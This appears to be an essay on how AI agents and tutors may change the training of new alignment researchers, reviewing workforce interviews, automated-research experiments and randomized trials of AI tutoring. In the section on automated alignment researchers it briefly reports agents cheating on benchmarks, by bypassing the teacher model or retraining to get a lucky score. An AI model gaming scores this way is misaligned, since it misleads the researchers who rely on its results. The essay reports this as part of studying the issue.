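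One engineer at a large company disagreed and said that juniors there still did and learned much the same things. Yu and Moon suggest that formal training programmes may protect juniors at large firms, but 14 interviews can't establish this. Their study records perceptions and didn't test anyone's skills. Because none of the juniors had a job yet, its account of what juniors lose at work comes entirely from seniors. Yu and Moon recruited participants through their own networks. They also acknowledge that entry-level hiring in the jobs most exposed to AI began to weaken before ChatGPT came out. Beane's study is stronger evidence because he watched the work directly and could compare it with open surgery.

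Senior alignment researchers could plausibly do without newcomers' help in the same way. A mentor who wanted a published result replicated might once have asked a fellow to do it, and seen which checks the fellow skipped. An agent can now do many such jobs overnight. Even a small research problem may no longer need a beginner. In *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro*, Gowers (2026) describes the model producing PhD-level mathematics in about an hour with no serious mathematical input from him.

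The parallel with surgery is imperfect. Surgical residents need patients to practise on, whereas a newcomer to alignment research can run experiments on a small language model at home. Fellowships also exist partly to train people, so mentors have a reason to keep fellows involved even when an agent would be quicker. Nanda often corrects his fellows' priorities without reading their code, which still works if the fellows use agents but set the priorities themselves. If an agent made the choices behind a plot, the mentor's criticism of the plot mostly corrects the agent's choices rather than the fellow's.

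Hospitals have begun to replace the lost practice. *Residents Build Robotic Surgery Skills in Intensive Hands-On Course* (Glasgow, 2026) describes a July 2026 course that gave 16 University of Colorado residents dedicated console time. One of Yu and Moon's engineers works on a team that does something similar for new programmers. Their first job might be to add a missing full stop and take the change through review to release. The team then gives them larger tasks without explaining how to solve them, and finally asks them to find a problem themselves. An alignment programme could also reserve tasks for trainees, but it would have to accept slower results.

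### Never learning a skill and losing one

Experienced people can also lose skills to automation, but that is a different problem from a newcomer who never learns to debug because they always delegate it. Yu and Moon point out that the US aviation regulator urges airlines to let pilots fly by hand, and that nuclear plant operators must periodically train on simulators. These measures maintain skills that people already have, so they don't address the newcomer's problem.

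The newcomer is also less likely to notice the problem. A senior researcher whose skills decline can remember being quicker, but one of the students told Yu and Moon, "I don't know what I don't know." Karamanis says that colleagues in his research group use agents regularly and produce solid work because they learned the slow way first, and that they could still work without AI, but more slowly. Evidence that experts keep their skills while using AI would therefore do little to show whether beginners acquire them.

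Even so, someone who fails to learn a skill in the first year may still learn it later. Bob could spend the second year working like Alice. The claim that newcomers may never acquire senior judgment also assumes that nothing later makes them go back and learn it. Karamanis gives a reason to think so, arguing that academic hiring rewards the number of papers, which gives Bob every reason to keep delegating until he is supervising students of his own. Alignment trainees face a similar pressure, but their incentives would change if programmes tested people without AI.

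### The comparison with earlier tools

Earlier tools also reduced how much people practised certain skills, but programming still has experts. Compilers translate readable code into machine instructions, so most programmers no longer write those instructions themselves. Software libraries calculate gradients that machine learning researchers once derived by hand, and search engines have removed the need to remember the details of every function. Coding agents might be the next such tool, and free newcomers to practise on harder problems. An expert comment from the University of Oxford (2026) takes a middle position, that delegating scientific work to computers is neither new nor necessarily bad but always has a downside.

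The usual reply is that earlier tools did not take over judgment. Karamanis does not object to asking a model for a forgotten plotting command, because the researcher has already done the thinking, but he does object to letting it choose the method or decide what the data mean. A compiler never decides which examples to throw out, whereas an agent asked to test whether a warning lowers a model's score has to decide how long the answers can be and how to count blank ones, and it might not mention either decision.

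The history of compilers only partly supports the objection. Expertise survived, but most programmers lost the ability to write machine code. That loss stopped mattering because compilers became so reliable that hardly anyone needs to check their output. Collins describes the same thing in laboratories, where a "turnkey" version of a difficult experiment can replace the tacit knowledge it used to require. Newcomers can probably delegate plotting and launching runs for the same reason. Designing an evaluation is different, because a request in plain English leaves many choices open.

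But the reply isn't quite right either. Earlier tools did make some choices for their users. A statistics package, for example, will run its default test on data that violate the test's assumptions. And the surgical robot took over no judgment, since a surgeon controlled every movement, yet most residents stopped learning because the surgeon no longer needed them.

It matters more that the newcomer still makes the choices and finds out whether they were right. An agent could write the whole script for the retraining experiment without weakening the newcomer's training much, as long as the newcomer decided how to score blank answers and then read enough transcripts to discover that the decision was wrong.

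## The view that the requirements for independence are changing

If newcomers lose little by having an agent write entire scripts for them, independent researchers may no longer need to be able to write scripts. Some people in the field go further and think AI is changing most of what a researcher must be able to do. They see little point in finding faster ways to train newcomers to the old standard, because they think the job it prepares them for is disappearing.

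On this view, r, the requirement factor in the formula for training time, is changing. Some who hold it think r is rising, because newcomers need judgment from the start. Others think r is falling, because directing an agent takes less hands-on skill.

### What employers told MATS

MATS's 23 interviews from late 2025 are the fullest account of what employers want. Most were about technical work, and fewer were about governance. The write-up synthesizes impressions, so it doesn't show how many employers held each opinion.

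MATS sorts people into three types that yams, Jones and colleagues described in *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024), after an earlier round of 31 interviews. Iterators run experiments quickly, usually on an existing research agenda. Connectors create new agendas by linking theory to experiments. Amplifiers know enough to do research but are most useful managing people and projects or explaining the work to others. In research on whether models hide their abilities, a Connector might be the first to argue that they could and to work out what would count as evidence. An Iterator would then test forty versions of the warning on six models, and an Amplifier would make sure that two teams didn't run the same tests. Experienced people often fit more than one type.

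The interviewees said the main shortage was of senior people who can supervise. Each can mentor only a few juniors before the mentoring gets worse, so organisations with money to hire still look for people who need hardly any supervision. Because they can't risk a bad hire, they rely mostly on having worked with the candidate or on a trusted colleague's recommendation, which are more informative than publications.

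AI seems to be adding to the problem. Some teams at the leading AI companies said their way of working had completely changed in three years, and they are moving towards agents that build entire features. Senior engineers get much more out of these agents than juniors do, because they notice when the code is badly designed and can tell the agent what to fix. Juniors often accept badly designed code, which somebody later has to rewrite. MATS concludes that automation may raise the standard people have to meet instead of lowering it.

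The interviewees expected to need fewer people for junior technical work within two to five years. Most technical organisations still preferred Iterators when MATS spoke to them, but a majority expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over the daily running of experiments. Few organisations wanted Connectors in 2024. When a reader asked how well the 2024 findings had held up, MATS replied that it hadn't formally checked, but its impression was that labs still want Iterators and now want them to have "extreme research taste".

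The change matters for training because Connectors take much longer to develop than Iterators. Yams and colleagues thought a technically able person with a problem to solve and a supportive community could become a useful Iterator relatively quickly, though someone from outside the field might need six months or more of preparation. Connectors develop mainly by arguing about AI safety with experts who have little time to spare, and they produce little along the way. If employers start wanting Connectors instead of Iterators, newcomers will need longer training even if AI doesn't change how fast anyone learns.

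New alignment researchers may also lose the job that has usually supported them while they train. Iterators can develop taste by running many experiments while contributing to somebody else's agenda, so their job has also served as training for a more senior one.

However, the bar for getting hired can rise without r rising. Suppose an employer used to hire people who could run a study, and let them learn to choose questions over the next three years. If the employer now hires only people who can already choose questions, newcomers must learn this before their first job. That is harder on them, but they must learn the same amount in total, so r is still 1. A shortage of supervisors could have the same effect without any AI. r rises only if choosing, running and judging a study takes more learning than before. The interviewees' remarks about juniors and bad code are some evidence of this,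 but they are mostly about software engineering.

### Stating the problem precisely

David Africa (2026) argues more directly in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* that the difficult part of the work has moved. Africa sorts research tasks by how easily AI can take them over. AI progresses fastest where people can check the output easily, the task is well specified and feedback comes quickly. It also helps if there is plenty of training data and the task doesn't draw on many fields.

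| Kind of work | Example | Africa's forecast in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying out a specified task | Running a set of benchmarks on a new model | Nearly full automation of most such alignment tasks within 6 to 12 months |
| Open-ended work within one field | Designing a new test for flattery | Steady progress, with some week-long tasks feasible by mid-2027 |
| Formalisation | Defining deception precisely enough to test for it | AI roughly doubles the pace, with no larger change within 18 months |
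| Strategic judgment | Deciding which research directions deserve effort | Probably the last kind that AI takes over |

Africa thinks the last two now limit alignment research more than execution does. Formalisation means turning a vague worry into a question that somebody can answer. For example, the worry might be that models hide their abilities. One could define hiding as scoring lower when warned about retraining, but that would include a model whose answers get cut off. One could also require that the model knew the right answers, which calls for a way to measure what it knows, or that it scored badly to avoid retraining, which calls for evidence about its reasons. An agent can run an experiment on any of these overnight and suggest twenty more definitions, but somebody still has to recognise which one captures the original worry.

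Africa therefore advises funders to stop paying mainly for people who implement things and to look for researchers with good taste who can direct a lot of automated work. The evidence is uneven. Africa reports that three of five research agendas had not found the right precise questions, but calls the quantitative evidence on formalisation "thin". Africa's main evidence on strategic judgment is that hardly anyone has claimed AI can do it. That was a reasonable inference in March, but it could go out of date quickly.

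### Automated alignment researchers

Two experiments from Anthropic's fellowship programme tested what agents can do once people have stated a problem precisely. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes the first, which dealt with a strong model that learns from a weaker teacher model. The teacher stands in for humans who will one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Researchers score a training method by the fraction it closes of the gap between the teacher's performance and the strong model's best possible performance. If the teacher gets 60% of questions right and the strong model could reach 80%, a method that brings it to 70% scores 0.5.

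Two human researchers spent seven days on four promising methods and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days, or 800 hours in total, proposing ideas, running experiments and sharing results on a forum. They reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000.

The agents' best method also worked on tasks they hadn't seen, scoring 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding. But it brought no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system. Anthropic tested only one method there and used a simple way to score it, so the result may reflect the trial's limits more than the agents'. The agents also tried to cheat. One noticed that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually correct, and told the strong model to pick it and ignore the teacher.

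*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) covers ten alignment failures, including deception, flattery and obeying instructions hidden in a document. For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the literature, propose a training method, write it up before seeing any results, and train a small model for about half an hour. It then received a score, calculated as a geometric mean across three to five benchmarks, so a method got zero if even one of them didn't improve.

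The top method for each failure also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents never saw. However, the models' ability to follow instructions fell in all ten cases, by about 10 to 12 points in five of them. These drops were within the margin of error, but some may have been real side effects of the methods.

Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for an average of two and a half years. Each person could spend up to eight hours on an idea, and together they submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and took 6.4 hours on average to overtake it. The comparison was lopsided, and Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct contest. The humans couldn't test and revise their ideas, and the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts.

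Another part of the study provides more evidence about r. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The two groups did about equally well, so an experienced researcher's suggestion about where to start apparently didn't help on these problems.

But before the agents started, people chose the ten failures and the benchmarks, accepting each benchmark only after reading about 25 examples and 25 model responses from it. In Africa's terms, humans did the formalisation and agents did most of what followed. Both experiments deliberately used problems with a clear score, which lets an agent learn from hundreds of attempts without waiting for a person's opinion. Anthropic says most alignment problems are not nearly so easy to score.

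Production models may soon be within reach. In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a somewhat stronger model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

### What OpenAI's agents finish unaided

Everyday research is less tidy, and agents succeed at it less often. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its agents had finished, without human help, an estimated 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. The company warned that staff may have changed which tasks they hand over, so better models may not account for the whole increase.

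The rates vary widely by type of work. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives 79% for monitoring training runs, 58% for analysis and 25% for writing the software that serves models to users. The Russian-language *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives 29% for building environments to train and evaluate models. This last figure is perhaps the most relevant to alignment, where much of the work is building tests.

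By October, the earliest date in Africa's forecast for nearly full automation of specified tasks had arrived, but these figures fall well short of that level. They are an imperfect test of the forecast, because OpenAI's staff presumably hand over many vague tasks, whereas Africa meant precise ones, and because the figures leave out work that agents finish with a little steering. In September, OpenAI said that people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

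Judgment still comes mostly from people. Researchers interviewed for Owen's *Automation of AI R&D* (2024) expected engineering to be easier to automate than generating ideas, and so far they have been right. When OpenAI's safety researchers named key ideas behind the company's two latest models, they credited people with all of them. Staff also said that agents lack research taste and produce poor work that someone must check closely before building on it, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026).

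### More to learn, or less

The case that the requirements for independence are falling is strongest for problems like those Chen and colleagues studied. Their agents did the reading, wrote the code and chose the methods, at about $4 an hour compared with $150 for the human researchers. Anthropic suggests that running many cheap experiments might make up for a lack of research taste, since agents can try the ideas a good researcher would have picked out. If so, a newcomer could do useful work with much less programming skill, and perhaps with less ability to spot promising methods.

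Those who think r is rising would reply that the newcomer must still know whether to believe the result. The best of 150 noisy scores almost always overstates how well its method works. Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of 1,601 methods as cheating, and in most of these an agent had just retrained the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. A researcher who had tuned models by hand would probably suspect this, but a newcomer who has only read leaderboards might not. Newcomers tend to lack skill in evaluation, which Anthropic itself says could replace the supply of ideas as the main bottleneck if volume does make up for taste.

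In an earlier example, a newcomer took three project cycles to learn debugging and eight to learn to choose problems, and learned both during the same projects. If agents make debugging skill unnecessary, the newcomer still needs eight cycles, so r stays at 1. Dropping a skill that is quicker to learn shortens the training only if learning it took up time of its own, so the first group needs this to be true. If people learned the two skills one after the other, for instance, the total would fall from eleven cycles to eight and r would be 0.73.

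The second group's argument requires the slow skill to take longer to learn. Suppose learning to choose problems and judge an agent's work on them takes ten cycles, where eight used to be enough. Then r is 1.25. With the speed factor of 1.7 from the 26-week project and no loss of learning per project, four years of training would still shrink to about 2.9. So r can rise while training gets shorter, even when people present these as rival views.

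If r is rising, experienced researchers should keep getting more from the same agents than newcomers do, even as the agents improve, and newcomers should need more completed projects before anyone trusts them to work alone. If r is falling, people who program badly should start running good studies, and mentors should find coding ability less and less useful for predicting who will become independent. Fellowships would then have little reason to select for it. Anthropic's fellowship still requires strong Python skills from people starting in January 2027, so at least one employer still acts as if hands-on skill matters.

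Job advertisements are consistent with rising requirements for independence, but they are weak evidence. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) counted 69 open posts at eight AI safety organisations on 17 June. Only 6%, or about four posts, were open to people early in their careers, and 46% had explicitly senior titles. But these titles included chief of staff and director, so many of the posts may not have been for researchers. There is also no earlier count to show whether the early-career share has fallen, and the shortage of supervisors would produce similar figures.

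### Whether judgment will stay scarce long enough

Both sides assume that a newcomer's judgment will still be needed by the time they develop it. Gleave estimates that it takes five years to become a research lead, so someone who starts in January 2027 would become one around the beginning of 2032. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Business Report's *OpenAI's AI agents are now outworking humans* describes this as a system that can generate research questions and run experiments with less human supervision. Even a MATS fellow who starts in January 2027 and gets a full year's extension would finish around March 2028.

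Some people close to the work take this possibility seriously. Infobae reports that one OpenAI researcher had "no confidence" that humans would stay ahead at generating ideas for much longer. Pretraining researchers had credited people with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. For its successor in November, they described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent, and one said that Codex had identified key insights.

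Africa gives a theoretical reason for the same worry. Taste might just be good reasoning combined with a search through possibilities. If so, a general improvement in reasoning could produce it quite suddenly. Better ways of checking claims about alignment could have a similar effect by giving agents the fast feedback that formalisation now lacks.

One reply is that such forecasts exceed what agents do in practice. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares them with data from inside two AI companies. Agents there succeeded 80% of the time only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on a well-known benchmark from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, were 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. Part of the gap comes from how METR measures task length. It uses the time a generally skilled programmer takes, and an expert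 in the relevant area can be up to ten times faster. An 80% success rate is also a demanding standard, and OpenAI's success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months. Naam gives good reason to doubt the earliest dates, but much less reason to expect that judgment will still be scarce in 2032.

Another reply is that people will need judgment to decide whether to trust an AI's judgment. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* argues that humans have a good record of evaluating ordinary empirical science and should be able to evaluate much of alignment research too. Conceptual work is harder to evaluate, because often the only way to do it is to think the work through. If an AI proposed a new definition of deception, no benchmark could show that it was the right one. This is a convincing argument that some people will need judgment, but a small number of senior researchers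 might be able to do all the evaluating, which would do little to help the 2,000 or more fellows finishing programmes this year.

Repeating Chen and colleagues' experiment on vaguer problems would help settle the matter. If AI is about to take over judgment, starting agents from an experienced researcher's idea should make no difference there either. If it isn't, the guided runs should do noticeably better. But somebody would have to judge which runs did better, and even experts often disagree on such problems.

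Newcomers have to choose a role before anyone knows how the requirements for independence will change. Someone who expects only a few useful years would normally do best as an Iterator, who can contribute almost from the start, but AI agents are taking over that role first.

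## Whether AI tutors speed up learning

Whichever role they choose, newcomers first have to learn a lot of settled material, including linear algebra, machine learning and the findings of the field's main papers. AI tutors seem most likely to help at this stage, and the evidence for it is the strongest because researchers have tested AI tutors on thousands of students.

The most informative tests are randomized trials, which randomly assign students to learn with or without an AI tutor. The groups are then alike on average, so a difference in their later scores probably comes from the AI. If students chose for themselves, the more motivated ones might pick the AI, and they would perhaps have done better anyway.

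Trials use different exams, so researchers compare them by effect size. A common measure is Cohen's d:

d = (average score with AI − average score without AI) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely students' scores spread around the average. If students without a tutor average 60 with a standard deviation of 20, and tutored students average 65, the gap is a quarter of a standard deviation, so d is 0.25. The middle student in the tutored group would score higher than about 60% of the untutored group. This is a large effect for education. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, cite a median effect of 0.10 across 747 trials of educational programmes.

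### Scores with the AI and without it

An AI can greatly improve students' work without teaching them anything. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) tested this on nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a maths topic, the pupils worked through practice problems, and then they took an exam without books or AI. For the practice problems, some classes had an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, some had a version built to tutor, and the rest had only their books and notes.

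Pupils with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher on the practice problems than pupils without AI, but 17% lower on the exam (d ≈ −0.19). The tutoring version raised practice scores by 127%. Its safeguards prevented the drop in exam scores, but pupils who used it did about the same on the exam as they would have with a textbook.

The Turkish pupils misjudged how AI had affected their learning. Bastani and colleagues found that those with the ordinary chatbot didn't think they had learned less, while those with the tutor thought they had done better on the exam. Contractor and Reyes found a similar error among undergraduates who had studied without AI, who guessed that it would have raised their scores on a later test by 25.5 percentage points, when the real effect was 3.9. Students who had been free to use AI guessed 3.0, so experience may make people more realistic, though it didn't help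 the Turkish pupils. If newcomers to alignment are enthusiastic about how fast they learn with AI, that is therefore weak evidence that they do learn faster, unless they have also tested themselves without it.

### Trials with university students

*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial closest to an alignment newcomer's situation. The trial covered 7,200 students in 55 classes over three semesters ending in spring 2026, and included graduate classes and subjects such as machine learning, statistics and optimization. Instructors designed their own AI tools, and classes were randomly assigned to get them immediately or a term later. Some instructors built coaches that responded to questions with further questions. Others built tutors for exam practice, or simulated people for students to interview.

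Scores on exams taken without AI rose by 0.32 standard deviations measured by student, or 0.26 measured by class. The result is encouraging but imprecise, because the 95% confidence interval for the first figure runs from 0.06, which is barely noticeable, to 0.59, which would be very large. Li and colleagues couldn't tell which tools worked, and they detected no change in engagement or in students' course ratings.

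Students can gain from an ordinary chatbot too. Contractor and Reyes gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. On a test taken without AI immediately afterwards, students who had been allowed to use it for the essay task scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others (d = 0.28). Part of that gain may come from cheating, because more students in the AI group admitted breaking the test's rules, and excluding everyone who admitted it cuts d to 0.15. On a second test a week later, when nobody broke the rules, the AI group still led by 3.9 points (d = 0.21), though this lead could more easily be due to chance.

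An AI may be about as good as a human tutor for an hour's practice on standard problems. In *StudentBench*, Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues (2026) gave 2,383 people, mostly aged 18 to 23, a test of questions like those in the GRE, an American graduate school entrance exam. Participants then spent an hour with one of 13 AI tutors, with a human tutor on a video call, or watching unrelated videos, and took a second test unaided. The AI tutors raised scores by about 6 points more than the videos did and came within a point of the human tutors. One AI tutor matched the humans for about 7 cents a session. The match held for maths questions, but Northcutt and colleagues couldn't establish it for verbal ones.

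However, an hour of unrelated videos is a weak comparison. The trial doesn't show that an hour with an AI teaches more than an hour with a textbook, which a newcomer would be more likely to use instead.

Two smaller studies also compare AI with human teaching. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) reports a trial with 165 British secondary pupils. Pupils with an AI tutor, whose every message was checked by a human tutor, solved 66.2% of new problems on later topics, compared with 60.7% for pupils with human tutors alone. *Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction* pooled four studies of simulated surgery with 268 participants and found a small advantage for AI, with low certainty.

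Average effects vary widely between meta-analyses. Contractor and Reyes pooled 14 other studies and got 0.19. Strohmaier, Bödefeld and colleagues (2026), in *LLAMA LIMA*, got 0.52 from 37 studies of mathematics learning, but 0.35 from the 12 that randomized individual learners. For programming, *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) got 0.14, too uncertain to distinguish from zero. That meta-analysis also combines studies that took the AI away for the test with studies that didn't. In April 2026 a journal retracted an earlier meta-analysis of ChatGPT and learning, one of the most cited, after finding discrepancies that undermined its conclusions.

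An effect size of 0.2 to 0.3 seems a fair guess for adults who use AI sensibly. People who teach themselves alignment at home might gain less. Strohmaier and colleagues estimate an effect of 0.68 when AI supplemented a teacher, 0.21 when neither group had a teacher, and 0.09 when AI replaced the teacher. The last two effects could easily be zero, and the studies differed in other ways, but the results give little support for replacing teachers with AI.

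### Learning more and finishing sooner

Most of these trials keep study time fixed and measure how much people learn, but a newcomer wants to know how much sooner they could reach the same level. Estimating that from the trials requires an assumption, for instance that learning builds up steadily over a study session.

Contractor and Reyes's students without AI could answer about 31% of the questions before studying and 50% a week after, a gain of about 19 points. Access to AI added 3.9 points, or roughly 20% more learning in the same time. If students learn at a steady rate, a student with AI would need 29 minutes to learn what took the others 35. If a whole research project worked like this session, the learning factor, λ, would be about 1.2, which is useful but far from halving study time.

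The most impressive result on time comes from a 2025 study in *Scientific Reports* by the physicist Gregory Kestin and colleagues at Harvard. In autumn 2023, fewer than 200 students in an introductory course each learned one topic in class and another from an AI tutor in their rooms. The classes were better than ordinary lectures because students worked on problems together and got feedback. Even so, KQED's *An AI Tutor Helped Harvard Students Learn More Physics in Less Time* reports that students learned more than twice as much with the AI, in less time.

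If that result held for a whole course, newcomers could get through three months of material in about six weeks. But the trial covered only two lessons, on surface tension and fluid flow, and tested students right after each one, so it doesn't show how much they remembered later. Someone also scheduled and supervised the AI sessions over Zoom, while a newcomer studying alone would need the discipline to keep going.

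AI doesn't always save students time when they control their own time. In *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education*, Yi, Xie and colleagues (2026) had 318 university students learn either game theory or Python in a single session. The game theory students took an average of 102 minutes with AI and 97 without, and the Python students took 104 with AI and 105 without. Fixed time limits on the assignment and the exam restricted how much time AI could save.

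Students can also finish sooner because they study less. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) follows millions of interactions on a commercial maths platform over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release. Students spent less time on problems and learned less. The study wasn't a randomized trial, but it shows why hours saved are a poor measure of faster learning.

The largest time saving came from the Digital Tutor, which the American defence research agency DARPA built for Navy computer specialists before language models existed. IDA, a defence research institute, compared three groups of twelve sailors. One group had trained with the tutor for 16 weeks, one had taken 35 weeks of classes, and one had an average of 9.2 years of experience. The tutored sailors did better than both other groups on knowledge and troubleshooting.

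These groups were tiny, and ordinary Navy service isn't designed to teach as efficiently as possible. Still, the comparison is a good reason not to assume that matching years of experience always takes years. Troubleshooting a network is somewhat like debugging an experiment, but a sailor can find out the same day whether the network works again, while a researcher may wait months to find out whether a question was worth asking.

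### What makes a good tutor

Bastani and colleagues used the same model for both of their chatbots, so the difference in exam scores came from the instructions. The tutoring version's instructions included teachers' notes on common mistakes and the correct solution to each practice problem, which kept it from teaching errors. It was also instructed to give hints without revealing the answer, which kept pupils from copying.

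The harm seems to have come mostly from copying. These pupils' most common message to the ordinary chatbot was "What is the answer?" The chatbot solved the practice problems correctly only 51% of the time, and its errors lowered pupils' practice scores a great deal. But the errors had much less effect on the matching exam questions, where pupils should have done especially badly if the errors had misled them.

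Current models make far fewer mistakes on textbook problems, so supplying the solutions probably matters less than it did in 2023. Copying may be more tempting now, because the copied answer is usually right.

Kestin's tutor also had the solutions. It kept its replies to a few sentences, gave one step at a time and encouraged students to try each problem before it revealed the answer. Most instructors in Li and colleagues' study also required students to attempt a problem or explain their reasoning first.

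Yi and colleagues' results fit this advice. Students who tried a problem before asking the AI, or who checked and corrected its answers, scored higher on the exam than students without AI. Those who copied its answers did about as well as students without AI. Since students chose how to use the AI, part of the difference may come from motivation or ability. Students with more prior knowledge were also more likely to use the AI well, so the least prepared newcomers may benefit least from it.

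Stronger evidence comes from six trials that Contractor and Reyes identified. The trials randomly assigned which participants were encouraged to adopt better habits, and all the participants compared had access to AI.

| What encouraged better habits | Learners | Effect on scores without AI |
|---|---|---|
| A tutor that withholds answers | Turkish high school pupils | +0.18 |
| Written guidance | Chilean university students | +0.22 |
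| A structured sequence of prompts | Undergraduates studying construction engineering | +0.78 |
| Required note-taking | Secondary pupils reading texts | +0.13 to +0.14 |
| A tutor that gives graduated help | Programming students | No detectable difference |
| Written guidance | University students learning Esperanto | No gain |

The Chilean result is especially relevant to research. According to J-PAL's *Guiding College Students' AI use Improves Learning*, the guidance encouraged step-by-step interaction, and students improved mostly on questions that required structured reasoning, not on multiple-choice ones.

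Making learners work alone first doesn't always help. *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (2025) describes a trial with 334 university students who studied economics texts. Some had an AI tutor throughout, and others had to read for ten minutes before they could use it. Contractor and Reyes estimated the effect at 0.34 with immediate access and 0.13 with delayed access, and the smaller figure could be due to chance. Ten minutes of reading may give a student less to think about than ten minutes of trying to solve a problem.

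A tutor that never gives answers causes other problems. *Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency* (Hou, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which half of 885 students switched off the restrictions when they could. Hou and colleagues built a tutor that starts with a question, gives more help each time the learner fails to use it, and returns to light hints once the learner makes progress. They compared it with an unrestricted assistant and a tutor that only asked questions, using 131 adults and three Python tasks. Learners found the adjustable tutor less frustrating than the question-only one. The adjustable tutor also gave the full answer less often, in one session in sixteen compared with one in six for the question-only tutor, which wasn't supposed to give answers. Hou and colleagues measured how people worked, but not how much they learned.

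An alignment newcomer can copy much of this by telling an ordinary model to ask for an attempt, give one hint and wait. Nanda suggests a similar method, in which learners explain a paper to the model and have it correct them. But learners who set their own rules can drop them whenever a problem gets annoying.

### From coursework to alignment research

The material in these trials had known answers, and the teaching lasted from less than half an hour to a university term. The results are therefore a reasonable guide to the first months of alignment training, when a newcomer studies linear algebra, learns how a transformer works and reads papers whose main results are well understood. Nobody in these trials had to choose a research question or decide whether to abandon one.

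The methods that make tutors effective also depend on somebody knowing the answer. In the earlier example, a model's maths score fell because a length limit cut off its answers. A tutor that had this explanation could suggest reading some transcripts, then point to the blank answers if the newcomer missed them. Without it, the tutor could still suggest general checks, but it couldn't judge whether the newcomer was getting closer. Kestin saw a milder version of this limit when he tried his tutor on homework. It showed promise on basic problems but not on advanced ones. Today's models can handle much harder problems, but on an open research question they still have no known answer to check a newcomer's work against.

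Suppose training takes four years, with the first three months spent on foundations. An AI tutor that halves that phase would save a month and a half out of 48 months, or about 3%. Halving is optimistic, though. If the tutor instead adds 20% to what people learn per hour, as in the conversion above, foundations would take two and a half months, and the saving would be about 1%.

The saving is larger for people who start with less background. Someone from another field might need a year of foundations before the same 45 months of research training. Halving that year would save six of the 57 months, or about 11%. Learning the foundations faster could also let people find out whether they like the work before they give up a job or commit to a PhD.

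Newcomers still have to learn settled material after the first months, because each project brings new techniques and papers. The 26-week project described earlier includes four weeks of reading. If a tutor halved that time without reducing the newcomer's understanding, it would save two weeks per project, or 16 weeks over eight projects, more than twice the saving from the foundation phase. The trials are weaker evidence for this saving than for the foundation-phase one, because a recent paper may be wrong in ways that neither the newcomer nor the tutor notices.

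## Whether people learn from work an AI does for them

AI tutors leave the work to the learner, but newcomers save the most time when a coding agent does it for them. Several recent trials have tested how much people learn from tasks that an AI does or helps with. One group does a task with AI and another does it without. Both groups then take a test, without AI, of what they can do or explain.

### Learning a new library

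Alignment newcomers often have to use a programming library they have never seen, and Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied this situation in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. Shen did the work as a fellow at Anthropic. After two pilots in which many people in the control group used AI anyway, Shen and Tamkin recruited 52 programmers for the main trial. All of them wrote Python at least once a week but had never used Trio, a library for programs that do several things at once. Alignment researchers need the same kind of programming to send thousands of prompts to a model in parallel.

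Participants had up to 35 minutes for two tasks. The first was to write a timer that printed each passing second while other functions ran, and the second was to retrieve a set of records and handle the missing ones. Everyone had instructions, examples and web search. Half also had a chat assistant running GPT-4o, which could see their code and write the whole solution if asked. Participants were told to work as fast as possible, but they knew a quiz would follow. It had 14 questions on finding bugs, reading code and understanding Trio's concepts.

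Participants with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and those without it averaged 67%, according to Anthropic's summary of the trial. The paper gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The effect size is 0.738 (p = 0.01), so the median participant in the AI group scored lower than about 77% of those who coded by hand.

In exchange, the AI group saved about two minutes (23 minutes instead of 25), a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.39). The true saving was probably a little larger, because four people without AI ran out of time before finishing the second task. But some participants spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant, which used up much of the time it could have saved them.

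The gap was widest on the debugging questions. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI had more bugs to fix, a median of three compared with one. Some of these were typing mistakes that taught them nothing about Trio. Others came from misunderstanding how the library works. For example, a programmer has to mark where the program should wait for a function to finish, and anyone who forgets gets a warning. People who worked out what the warning meant had learned something that was on the quiz. This fits Karamanis's claim that failures are the curriculum, although the trial didn't vary the number of errors separately from the use of AI.

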